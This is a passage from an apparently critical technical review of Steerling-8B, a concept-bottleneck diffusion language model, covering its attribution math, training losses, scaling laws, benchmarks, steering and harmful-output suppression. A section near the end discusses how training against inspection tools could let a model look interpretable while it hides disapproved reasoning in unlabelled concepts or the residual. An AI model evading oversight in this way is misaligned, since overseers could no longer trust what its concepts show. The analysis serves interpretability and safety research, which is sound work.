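A known concept's contribution is therefore its activation times a measure of how well its embedding aligns with the token's row in *W*. Only the activation depends on the context.

The formula is exact partly by definition. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave of *h*, so the three parts always add up to *h*, and *W* receives the same vector as it would without the module. When the finished model runs normally, the module divides up a prediction without changing it, so only training can push the model to express predictions through concepts.

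In December 2025 Guide Labs described an earlier, stricter version of the design, in which a module passed only the known and unknown parts to *W*, making it a true bottleneck. The released model, introduced in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), also includes the residual. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the residual out and found that the model lost too much capability.

The unknown part can't replace the residual completely, because it can vary in only 256 dimensions, however many concepts contribute to it. There are three unknown concepts for every known one, about 101,000 in all, and a full table of their embeddings would be the largest component of the module. To save memory, the developers build every unknown embedding as a mixture of the same 256 vectors, which makes the table about 15 times smaller. The known part or the residual has to represent anything in *h* that lies outside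 those 256 dimensions. Raising the number of unknown concepts from three to five per known concept brought no measurable gain, as would be expected if the 256 dimensions limit the unknown part more than the number of concepts does.

### Why "court" and not "match"

Suppose the model has to complete "The dispute over the striker's contract will end in", with "court" and "match" as the main candidates. In this invented example, "law" has an activation of 0.9 and "sports" has an activation of 0.2, and the other known concepts are inactive:

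| Part | Contribution to "court" | Contribution to "match" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | +1.71 |
| Sports | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Residual | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Logit | 3.20 | 2.09 | +1.11 |

The lead of 1.11 makes "court" about three times as probable as "match", because e raised to the power of 1.11 is about 3.

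As with "Rome" and "Milan", the first column would be misleading on its own. "Sports" adds 0.3 to the logit of "court", presumably because tennis and basketball have courts, so a list of contributions would show it as a reason for predicting "court". But it adds more to "match", so on balance it counts against "court". The unknown concepts make the second-largest contribution to "court", 0.8, but they add slightly more to "match". Only "law" adds more to "court" than to "match", so it alone explains why "court" has the higher logit.

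We can also use the table to predict the effect of an edit. Setting "law" to zero removes 1.80 from "court" and 0.09 from "match", which leaves them at 1.40 and 2.00, so "match" would have the higher logit. This happens once the activation of "law" falls below about 0.32. Raising "sports" from 0.2 to more than about 0.64 would have the same effect. In both cases the program has to keep the residual at its original value. If it recalculated the residual as *h* minus the edited parts, the new residual would cancel the edit and both logits would return to their original values.

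This kind of explanation depends on which alternative the predicted word is compared with. Suppose a third candidate, "tribunal", gets 1.71 from "law", nothing from "sports", 0.1 from the unknown concepts and 0.1 from the residual, for a logit of 1.91. "Court" leads it by 1.29, but "law" supplies only 0.09 of that, since both words are legal. The unknown concepts supply 0.7, perhaps because they encode that "end in court" is a common phrase. The topic therefore explains why "court" scores higher than "match", but its lead over "tribunal" comes mostly from something without a label.

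Steerling-8B doesn't make these comparisons by default. Its concept attribution adds up each concept's contributions to the logits of the tokens the model produced in a chunk. In the example, "sports" would get credit for 0.3. A concept that raised the logit of every token in the vocabulary by the same amount could rank first without affecting which tokens the model chose.

### Training each part for its job

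The main training loss is the usual one for a masked diffusion model. Alone, it would not require the module to use the concept named "law" to represent law, or to use the concepts at all. Madsen and colleagues therefore add three more losses and make some changes to what reaches *W* during training.

**Concept loss.** The labels from Atlas apply to whole chunks of text, and the known head produces activations for single tokens. To compare the two, the developers treat each activation as a probability and compute the chance that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

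P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

They call this OR-aggregation, because the concept counts as present if it occurs at the first token, or the second, or any other. With activations for "law" of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three masked tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. If the chunk has the label, the loss is −log(0.78), or about 0.24. If it doesn't, the loss is −log(0.22), or about 1.53.

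The formula leaves the position of a concept within the chunk to the model, but it doesn't reward precise placement. A hundred masked tokens with an activation of only 0.02 each give a combined probability of 0.87, so a faint activation spread across the chunk does almost as well as a strong one at the right word. Also, if the words that express a concept are visible, the loss still rewards activating the concept at some masked token nearby. Activations summed over a chunk are therefore more trustworthy than the activation at any one word.

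The **reconstruction loss** trains the unknown head to account for what the labelled concepts leave out. The developers subtract the sum of the embeddings of the chunk's labelled concepts from *h*, then penalise the squared distance between the result and the unknown part. If the known head reproduced the labels and the unknown head matched its target, the residual would be zero.

Because the labels have no positions, the calculation subtracts the same total at every token of the chunk. In a chunk about a trial, it subtracts the whole "law" embedding even at a comma, and the unknown head has to learn to add back whatever part of that embedding the comma's hidden state never contained. The unknown concepts may therefore partly correct for coarse labels.

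**Independence loss.** The reconstruction loss doesn't stop an unknown concept from duplicating "law". The developers therefore compute the covariance between each entry of the known part and each entry of the unknown part, across all masked tokens in a training batch, and add up the squares. An unknown concept that became active whenever "law" did would raise the total, and training would push it towards something else. This loss changes only the unknown head, so it doesn't alter the labelled concepts.

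Covariance measures only linear relationships. An unknown variable that was high when "law" was either very active or very inactive, and low in between, could have zero covariance with it. Madsen and colleagues consider covariance the right measure because the parts combine by addition. That reasoning applies to the logits, but two variables can still share information that covariance doesn't detect.

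The loss worked for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues attributed the rise to two schedules that became demanding at the same time. By then, a large share of tokens was masked, and the model depended more on its own concept predictions. They also noticed that nothing kept the residual from duplicating the known concepts. In mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens, they split the loss into separate terms for the unknown part and the residual. The measured overlap between the known and unknown parts fell by 19%. The overlap then rose well above its earlier level when they trained the model to follow instructions, and they could offer only a hypothesis about why.

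**Teacher forcing.** Early in training, the outputs of the two heads are mostly noise. The program therefore often replaces the known part with the total that the labels imply, and the unknown part with the target from the reconstruction loss. The two replacements add up to *h*, so when both are used, *W* gets the same input as in an ordinary model, and the rest of the network can learn while the heads are still inaccurate.

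Substituting the labels also limits leakage, for the same reason that independent training did in the x-ray models. The main loss can't push information about grammar into the "law" activation when a label has replaced that activation. The developers always substituted the labels at the start of training and lowered the probability of substitution to one half by the end of pretraining. Going lower made the known concepts' embeddings match their names less well. In mid-training they reduced the probability to zero, because no labels are available when someone uses the model. From then on, the concept loss is the main protection against leakage into the labelled variables.

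**Residual dropout.** Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. The developers apply it to the residual, which makes predictions that rely on the residual less reliable and so encourages the model to route information through the concepts. They used a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 from mid-training onwards. Even at the higher rate, most of the residual's values get through, so the model can still use it.

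Mid-training also limited the number of concepts used at each token. Before then, all of the roughly 135,000 concepts could contribute a little to every logit, and the full sum was exact but too long to read. The module now uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms. That is still a lot for one word, and up to four-fifths of the terms have no label from Atlas. Whatever the concepts below the cut-off represented remains in *h*, and by the formula for the residual, it moves into the residual unless one of the 160 represents it instead.

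## What the concept constraint costs in capability

Researchers have long suspected that making a model understandable must make it less capable. An ordinary language model only has to predict text. Steerling-8B also has to match concept labels, keep its known and unknown concepts apart and express its predictions through them, and any of these requirements could make its predictions less accurate. The concept module also uses parameters and computation that could have gone into the transformer.

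Madsen and colleagues accept that the concept constraint reduces capability somewhat, and ask whether the loss grows with model size. Developers could make up for a small, fixed loss with extra training, but a growing one would hurt the largest models most.

The loss in capability depends on how strict the constraint is. In a comparison of models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the strict version, which had no residual, scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. The version with the residual scored 36%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

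In December 2025, however, Guide Labs had reported almost no loss of capability for an earlier design that also lacked a residual. At each of three sizes, it trained one model with the module and one without, using the same transformer and data, and the two models' average accuracy on five tests was nearly the same. The later design may lose more because it compresses the unknown concepts into 256 dimensions and, without a residual, has little room for anything the labelled concepts miss.

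### Comparing models at equal compute

A fair comparison has to give each kind of model its best chance. Developers can spend the same amount of computation on a large model that sees little text or on a small model that sees a lot, and adding a concept module could change which works better. An IsoFLOP experiment deals with this by fixing the budget. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training takes roughly

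C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Under a fixed budget *C*, doubling the model's size therefore halves the text it can train on. Developers train several sizes and plot each model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the correct tokens. The points form a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the best size and the lowest loss for that budget. Repeating this at several budgets shows how both change with compute:

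best size ∝ C^a

lowest loss ∝ C^(−b)

Madsen and colleagues did this for four families of models: autoregressive and diffusion, each with and without the module. All four used the same training data and optimiser. Each family had four budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. The fitted exponents, with 90% intervals, were:

| Family | Size exponent *a* | Loss exponent *b* |
|---|---|---|
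| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503–0.551) | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) |
| Autoregressive + concepts | 0.621 (0.580–0.698) | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541–0.707) | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) |
| Diffusion + concepts | 0.503 (0.442–0.598) | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) |

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss of the autoregressive models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it, and that of the diffusion models by about 11% and 15%. The gap between ordinary and interpretable models therefore shrinks over the tested range, which supports the claim that the module's penalty doesn't grow with compute. The shrinking gap conflicts with the fixed offset that Madsen and colleagues describe, which would require nearly equal loss exponents with and without the module.

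They have a good explanation for the difference. Every model in the sweep, however small its transformer, uses the same 33,732 known concepts and three times as many unknown ones. The smallest transformer has 9.2 million parameters and its concept module has 73.6 million, or 89% of the total. The module also uses about two-thirds of that model's operations per token, by Madsen and colleagues' compute formula. In Steerling-8B, the module accounts for only 4% of the parameters and roughly 3% of the operations. Its share falls because its size grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the transformer's grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers.

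The smallest interpretable models are therefore at a severe disadvantage, and some of their faster improvement with size is only that disadvantage shrinking. If the exponents held at every size, models with the module would eventually predict text better than models without it, and the design gives no reason to expect that.

The overhead shrinks only if the concept library stays the same size, but Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the library to millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two vectors as long as the hidden state, one to detect it and one to represent it. At Steerling-8B's size, a million known concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model, unless the developers compressed the vectors.

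The size exponents are harder to interpret. The module raises the exponent in autoregressive models and lowers it in diffusion models. An appendix to the technical report gives two values, 0.503 and 0.686, for the diffusion models with concepts. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in this kind of curve fitting, for example when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one.

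In their report's summary, Madsen and colleagues say the comparison spans three orders of magnitude of compute, but their budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Training Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep. A formula fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, which allows for a minimum loss that training cannot remove, predicted a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave correct tokens about 10% less probability than predicted. The forecast was good for such a large extrapolation, and a straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25. But it only shows that Steerling-8B performs about as well as smaller models of its own kind would suggest. Measuring how much the module reduces performance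 at 8 billion parameters would require an otherwise identical model without it, which Guide Labs has not reported.

### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of how well the module does its job.

**Concept loss** measures how closely the model's concept predictions for unseen chunks match the annotator's labels. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, but low values are easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would score about 0.0027. AUC, a ranking measure, is more informative. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen case with a concept label gets a higher score than one without it 96.2% of the time.

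**Independence loss** is the covariance penalty from training, calculated on unseen text. A lower value means less linear overlap between the known and unknown parts of the hidden state.

**Concept contribution** is the share of a logit that comes from the concepts and not from the residual:

(|known · W(y)| + |unknown · W(y)|) / (|known · W(y)| + |unknown · W(y)| + |residual · W(y)|)

In the invented "court" example, the known concepts contributed 2.10, the unknown ones 0.80 and the residual 0.30, so the concept contribution is 2.90 / 3.20, or 91%. The average for Steerling-8B is 87.6%. The measure doesn't distinguish between known and unknown concepts, so a model could score highly while most of its predictions came from variables without labels. Removing the residual also raises the score to 100%, even though it made the test models worse.

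**Known concept alignment** is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's label matches the tokens it promotes most.

All four improved with compute in both autoregressive and diffusion models. The trend in compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among checkpoints (an R² of 0.49 to 0.75), which is modest. Two models with the same budget can divide it differently between parameters and text, and a fit that treated these separately raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94. For the diffusion models, the two fits gave these predictions for Steerling-8B:

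| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute (R²) | Predicted from size and tokens (R²) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 (0.65) | 0.002 (0.89) | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 (0.75) | 0.62 (0.94) | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 (0.50) | 0.844 (0.88) | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 (0.64) | 3.97 (0.93) | 3.77 |

Most of the predictions were close. Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than the compute-only fit predicted, a result that Madsen and colleagues emphasise. But it was two and a half times as high as the other fit predicted, and that fit had matched the small models more closely.

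Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) found that concept loss and independence loss depended mostly on model size, alignment mostly on the amount of training text, and concept contribution on both. It suggests that a larger hidden state has more room to keep concepts apart, and that more text clarifies what each concept means. Developers with a fixed budget therefore can't optimize all four measures at once.

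Madsen and colleagues conclude that, by these measures, a larger model becomes easier to understand.

But some of the improvement may have come from the concept library being far too large for the small models and a better fit for the larger ones. In Guide Labs' December 2025 pilot, concept detection, measured by AUC, stayed flat as models grew. None of the four measures covers the transformer layers that produce the hidden state.

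### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

Standard tests show how capable the finished model is. The base average below covers seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The instruction-tuned average covers six, only some of them the same. Madsen and colleagues estimate how much compute each base model used relative to Steerling-8B:

| Model | Training compute | Base average | Instruction-tuned average |
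|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The base model's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six, which fits the claim by Madsen and colleagues that it comes within roughly 10%. They also claim that it beats models with comparable budgets. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, which is the closest match because it is also a masked diffusion model. The instruction-tuned version does worse, trailing LLaMA3 by almost 22 points and falling behind DeepSeek, which the base model beat.

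These comparisons can't show how much the concept module reduces capability, because the models also differ in training data, compute and method. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' own reports, so the test conditions may differ too. The gap between the LLaDA and Steerling-8B base models is concentrated in a few tests. LLaDA leads by 26 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 23 on a harder mathematics test. The two are level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on two other tests. Without the mathematics tests, LLaDA's average lead falls from about 10 points to about 4.

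Much of the model's weakness in mathematics comes from its training data. Just over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code, and Madsen and colleagues noticed the problem only at the end of pretraining. When they trained the model on another 10 billion tokens from a mixture rich in mathematics, its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.1%. They also cite another group's diffusion models, which had a similar shortfall after training on the same main corpus.

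The masking schedule caused a second problem. During pretraining, the developers gradually raised the average share of masked tokens from about 20% to 80%. In a small trial, this schedule had looked slightly better than a constant mix of masking rates. In the full run, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. With most of the text hidden, the model had little context to learn from.

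Madsen and colleagues tested this explanation by continuing training from the same checkpoint for 10 billion tokens under two masking schedules. Heavy masking left MMLU at 28.0%, while a uniform mix of masking rates raised it to 41.6%. Both runs included the concept module, so the difference of nearly 14 points came from the masking schedule alone. After the full mid-training run, which also used better data, MMLU reached 46.4%.

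These recoveries show that the module didn't cause all of Steerling-8B's weaknesses, but they don't show how much of the remaining gap it did cause. The best evidence on that is still the paired small models, which differ only in whether they have the module. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because masking makes it easier to measure the effect of removing a word. Both models in each pair use diffusion, so comparing them doesn't show whether that choice reduced capability. LLaDA's results suggest that diffusion itself is not a large obstacle.

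In *Interpretability without actionability*, an outside test, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the 144 urgent cases among 400 descriptions of patients. Steerling-8B caught 35% of them, compared with 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and raised more false alarms. Like the benchmark tables, this test can't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the two models differ in many other ways. The version of Steerling-8B that Guide Labs had released a month before the paper was a base model, without Qwen's instruction tuning.

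*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, but the model is still small. LLaMA3 8B, a compact model from 2024, used about 16 times as much training compute, and the frontier models of 2026 are far larger. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the same concept module would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but no one has tested how it would affect such a model's capability.

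## When a concept attribution explains an output

Suppose an attribution states that "law" added 1.80 to the logit of "court". The number has to be true of the model, and "law" has to be a fair name for the variable behind it. Madsen and colleagues divide these demands into five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables take part in the computation that produces the logit.
2. Agreement: the attribution predicts how the logit will change when someone edits a variable, before anyone runs the edited model.
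3. Validity: training has prepared the model for edits of that kind.
4. Interpretation: each label accurately describes what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest.

Agreement has a simple formula, in which ξ is the largest error the user will tolerate:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

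If the attribution implies that switching off "law" will lower the logit by 1.80, and the edited model's logit falls by 1.60, the error is 0.20. Madsen and colleagues group the first three conditions as causal faithfulness and the last two as semantic faithfulness. A "sports" variable that also encodes gender could meet the first three but still fail on interpretation.

### The charges against post-hoc explanations

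Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual tools for explaining a finished model don't reliably meet these conditions. They accept that any of the tools can work in a particular case, but say that ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

Probes can't show that a model uses the information they find. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered linguistic information from randomised embeddings, and others in which probes detected features that the model carried but didn't use. Defenders of probing answer with amnesic probing, which erases the probed information from the hidden state and checks whether the predictions change. Madsen and colleagues say that such methods prevent some false discoveries but don't fully settle whether a model uses the information it contains. That seems a little harsh, since erasure tests use directly, although it may also remove other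 information that lies in the same direction.

Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct hidden states, and a feature can help with reconstruction without contributing to the prediction. The features also vary between random seeds. Shani used this as the main evidence for designing concepts in advance, and Barez and colleagues list it among the method's failure modes. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which random baseline autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on tests of concept detection and causal editing.

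Two runs with different seeds could learn different features and still both predict the effects of edits correctly. For example, one might learn a feature for Italian cities and the other might learn separate features for Rome and Milan. Researchers then can't treat either dictionary as the model's own list of concepts, but they can still test a single feature by switching it off. The random baselines are a bigger problem for this defence than the variation between seeds, because a defender would rely on the editing tests to show that a feature is real.

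Critics object that a gradient measures how the logit responds to a tiny change in the input, while a person usually wants to know what would happen without the word. Suppose "boot" is so decisive that the logit of "Rome" has levelled off. A tiny change to the word then has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero, even though removing the word would lower the logit by 3. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a missing word to the actual one. Madsen and colleagues include Integrated Gradients in their criticism of gradient methods, but then use it for Steerling-8B's input attribution.

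Even when every explanation is faithful, two models with nearly the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations, with the same feature counting for a prediction in one and against it in the other. Guide Labs' fixed concept list gives every run explanations of the same form, but two runs can still attribute very different shares of the same prediction to the concept "law".

### Why the parts always add up

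Steerling-8B's breakdown is exact because the residual is whatever remains of *h* after the concepts are subtracted. The sum would be exact with any concepts, which weakens what looks like the model's main advantage over these tools.

A breakdown can add up exactly to the logit even when one of its terms is meaningless. In the "court" example, the known concepts contributed 2.10 to the logit, the unknown ones 0.80 and the residual 0.30. Suppose the embedding of "law" is replaced with a random vector that contributes −0.40 instead of 1.80. The known part falls to −0.10 and the residual rises to 2.50, so the total is still 3.20.

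An exact sum is no evidence that the concepts are real, because anyone can produce one for GPT-2. They can choose a list of vectors, give them arbitrary names and activations, and call the remainder the residual. The contributions, including the residual's, will sum to the right logit.

Agreement is almost as easy to get at this point in the model. Since *W* is linear, subtracting any vector *v* from *h* changes the logit of "court" by exactly

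−v · W(court)

The prediction is exact whether *v* is the "law" embedding, a feature from an autoencoder trained on the last layer, or noise. Madsen and colleagues are right that an additive bottleneck achieves agreement with zero error, but that guarantee comes from the linearity of *W* and covers only a single prediction. Once the program fills a blank with "match" instead of "court", the hidden states at the remaining blanks change, and the formula doesn't predict how.

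Whether an attribution is native depends on what stays fixed during the edit. In the earlier "court" example, setting "law" to zero changes the logit only if the residual keeps its old value. The stricter design that Guide Labs described in December 2025 avoided this ambiguity because it had no residual, so removing a concept's contribution had to change the input to *W*.

The argument for the released model therefore depends on how training changed *h*. Residual dropout matters most, because while it is active *W* receives something other than *h*. The transformer can limit the effect of this dropout by producing hidden states whose useful content lies in the concept parts. The concept loss also trains the transformer to produce hidden states from which the labelled concepts are easy to detect.

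The reconstruction loss provides weaker support. It updates only the unknown head, so the unlabelled concepts are trained to fit whatever hidden state the transformer produces. A sparse autoencoder does much the same, but it is trained after the model is finished.

A concept attribution can be exact even when the concepts don't closely match their labels. In a small experiment, the developers lowered the rate at which they substituted true labels to one half in one model and to zero in another. The two models were equally capable, and the attribution was exact in both. But the rating of how well the concepts' top tokens matched their labels reached about 3.7 out of 5 in the first model and stalled near 2.6 in the second, so the developers kept substituting true labels half the time.

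Different combinations of concepts can also add up to the same vector. Suppose the hidden state had two dimensions and the library contained "sport" = (1, 0), "law" = (0, 1) and "sports law" = (1, 1). The vector (1, 1) could then be "sports law" at full strength or "sport" and "law" together. Both give the same logits but different explanations. The module's 33,732 concept embeddings can't all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, although Madsen and colleagues say that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own embedding. Many combinations of known concepts must therefore add up to the same vector, and the trained detectors pick one.

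Guide Labs criticizes post-hoc methods on the grounds that activations have infinitely many decompositions and nothing singles out the correct one. For the known concepts, the labels give a reason to prefer one decomposition. The 101,196 unknown concepts have no labels and share only 256 dimensions, so the same criticism applies to them.

### How much the concepts account for

The residual could in principle absorb everything, so it matters how much of the logit comes from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that this share rose from 87.6% to 89.3% with instruction tuning. Guide Labs gave a figure of over 84% when it released the first version of the model.

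All of these figures combine the known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't report the known concepts' share separately, though readers would want that figure most because only the known concepts have labels that people fixed in advance.

Another of the small experiments suggests that the unknown concepts matter a good deal. The concepts' share was about 90% when the developers gave every unknown concept its own independent embedding, and about 80% when they built the embeddings from 256 shared vectors, as in Steerling-8B. Known concepts matched their labels equally well in both cases, so the difference of about ten points depended on how well the unknown concepts could fit the hidden state.

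The measure also uses absolute contributions, ignoring their signs. Suppose the known concepts contribute +5 to a logit, the unknown ones −5 and the residual +1. The concepts cancel out, so the logit equals the residual's contribution of 1, but the concepts' share under this measure is 10/11, or 91%. Madsen and colleagues don't say how often such cancellation occurs.

Removing the residual from the finished model is a better test, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts contributions. Guide Labs did this and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is good evidence that much of the information those benchmarks need reaches *W* through the concept parts. Removing the unknown part as well would be more informative, because it would show what the model can do with named concepts alone.

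### When the label leaves something out

High coverage is of little use if the labels are wrong. Leakage can enter a variable like "sports" in two ways. Its activation may vary with something other than sport; for example, it may be higher in match reports about men. Or its embedding may raise the logits of words that have nothing to do with sport, such as "him".

Madsen and colleagues don't measure how well their protections against leakage work. Their independence loss compares the known part with the unknown part, so it can't detect gender inside "sports". The concept loss measures only whether the model finds the right concepts in a chunk, and the alignment rating uses only each concept's top tokens. A more direct test would be to check whether the strength of "sports" predicts the gender of the people in passages that are all about sport. Another would be to round every known activation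 to 0 or 1. If predictions then became much worse, the exact values must have contained useful information.

A residual can carry this extra information instead. Bhan and colleagues note that adding one reduces leakage but makes the model less interpretable, so two of the five conditions are in tension. Training that shrinks the residual to raise coverage may push unlabelled information into the named concepts. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts reduce this risk, which is a good reason to have them even though they make the coverage figure harder to interpret.

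The developers ran into a related problem when they tried to suppress a concept labelled academic and commercial publishing. Subtracting its contribution lowered the logits of publishing words, as they intended, but it also raised unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The concept had been lowering those tokens all along, which nobody would guess from its name. They now subtract only the positive effects:

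new logit = old logit − s × max(0, effect of the concept on that token)

Here *s* sets the strength of the suppression. With *s* = 1, suppressing a concept that adds 2 to "publisher" and subtracts 1.5 from "problem" would lower "publisher" by 2 and leave "problem" unchanged, whereas plain subtraction would raise "problem" by 1.5. This makes suppression more useful in practice. But it no longer removes the contribution that the attribution reports, so the exact formula for plain removal doesn't describe the edit users make.

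### Does training on explanations only make them look right?

In a post about the Guide Labs release, a user of the forum LessWrong compared the concept loss to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tools used to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to look interpretable while the named concepts have no effect on its decisions.

The comparison is only partly fair. The technique is dangerous mainly when training penalizes a model for what an inspection reveals, for example when a detector flags deceptive reasoning and training then rewards whatever avoids the flag. The concept loss rewards concepts for matching the subject of the text, not for looking harmless, so a passage about explosives is supposed to activate concepts about explosives.

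The concepts also have some effect on the output, since editing one while holding the residual fixed changes the logits. But a narrower version of the objection still holds. A transformer could predict "court" because it has memorised the phrase "end in court", and activate "law" because the surrounding text is about law. Nothing in the training rules this out, since the model would satisfy both the main loss and the concept loss. The attribution method would then attribute the prediction to "law", even though earlier layers had reached it in another way.

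The objection may apply more strongly to what Guide Labs hopes to do next. Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding future models for the concepts they use to make decisions, as well as for what they write. A model trained this way could earn the reward by moving a disapproved idea into an unlabelled concept, the residual or a variable with a more acceptable name.

### Steering as a test

Steering offers evidence that the algebra can't provide. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the program scales the concept's embedding to length one and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. The edit passes through the remaining layers, which aren't linear, so steering succeeds only if the transformer treats that direction as the concept.

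Some concepts affect the logits more strongly than others, so the program adjusts the strength γ for each:

γ = τ / (largest logit increase the direction can cause)

With the same target τ, a direction that adds at most 2 to any logit gets a quarter of the strength of one that adds at most 0.5.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, ran an early test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A Mistral model scored each text on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The concept's direction clearly affects the output, but the test didn't compare steering with the obvious alternative of asking for the concept in the prompt.

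Madsen and colleagues did include it. They tested 72 random concepts on a late pretraining checkpoint, scoring both concept and quality from 0 to 2. For the prompting baseline, they put the concept's label and description before the text. The last column is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

| Method and model | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, pretrained | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
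| Prompting, pretrained | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, pretrained | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, mid-trained | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. Prompting is also a hard baseline to beat in ordinary language models.

Roughly one third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the developers injected them. This fails validity, the third condition set by Madsen and colleagues, who attribute the failure to pretraining that never included an injected concept. The module's design probably also contributed, because it uses one set of parameters to detect "law" and another to represent it. The labels shape both sets, but no pretraining loss requires the detector to respond to the embedding.

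During mid-training, the developers therefore trained the model to be steered. They prepared about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens, injected the matching concepts at masked positions and added two losses:

respond loss = −log(activation of the injected concept)

express loss = −log(total probability of the concept's characteristic words)

Comparing two runs of 10 billion tokens, one with steering training and one without, isolates its effect. Steering training raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, but it raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139, and performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. Without steering training, the concept score had already risen from the pretrained model's 1.072 to 1.208, so most of the improvement on that measure came from ordinary mid-training.

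The final model's harmonic mean of 1.148 is still just below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the older checkpoint. Madsen and colleagues don't report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, which may well respond better to prompts too. They say the concept now activates after a single injection, but they give no new figure for the third that had failed.

Averages can also make a poor method look better than it is. If half the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text would have scored 0 on one measure. Madsen and colleagues therefore also compute the harmonic mean for each text before averaging. This average rose from 0.843 to 0.963, so individual texts did improve.

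Training the model to respond to steering makes it more useful but makes steering a weaker test of the attributions. Before this training, a successful injection was evidence that the transformer had learned to use the direction without being trained to. Afterwards, the model responds partly because it was trained to. Even a clean success would show only that a concept can produce a certain kind of text, not that it produced a particular sentence without steering.

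### Suppressing harmful outputs

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a more practical experiment, using prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar topics. The base model gave harmful responses to 80% of the prompts. Concept control lowered this to 29%, a bigger reduction than the developers got by training a LLaMA 8B model on 10,000 corrective examples.

The experiment combined two methods. The first suppresses the concepts that are active during a harmful output. This can help test the attributions, because if they identify the right concepts, suppressing those concepts should remove the harm. The second copies the whole pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model's response. This could work even if the attribution had misidentified the cause of the harmful answer, because it replaces all the concept activations.

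Guide Labs doesn't give clearly separate results for the two methods, so it is hard to know how much the attributions contributed. It also doesn't report how often the same controls spoil answers to harmless questions. It calls the experiment an initial evaluation and says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

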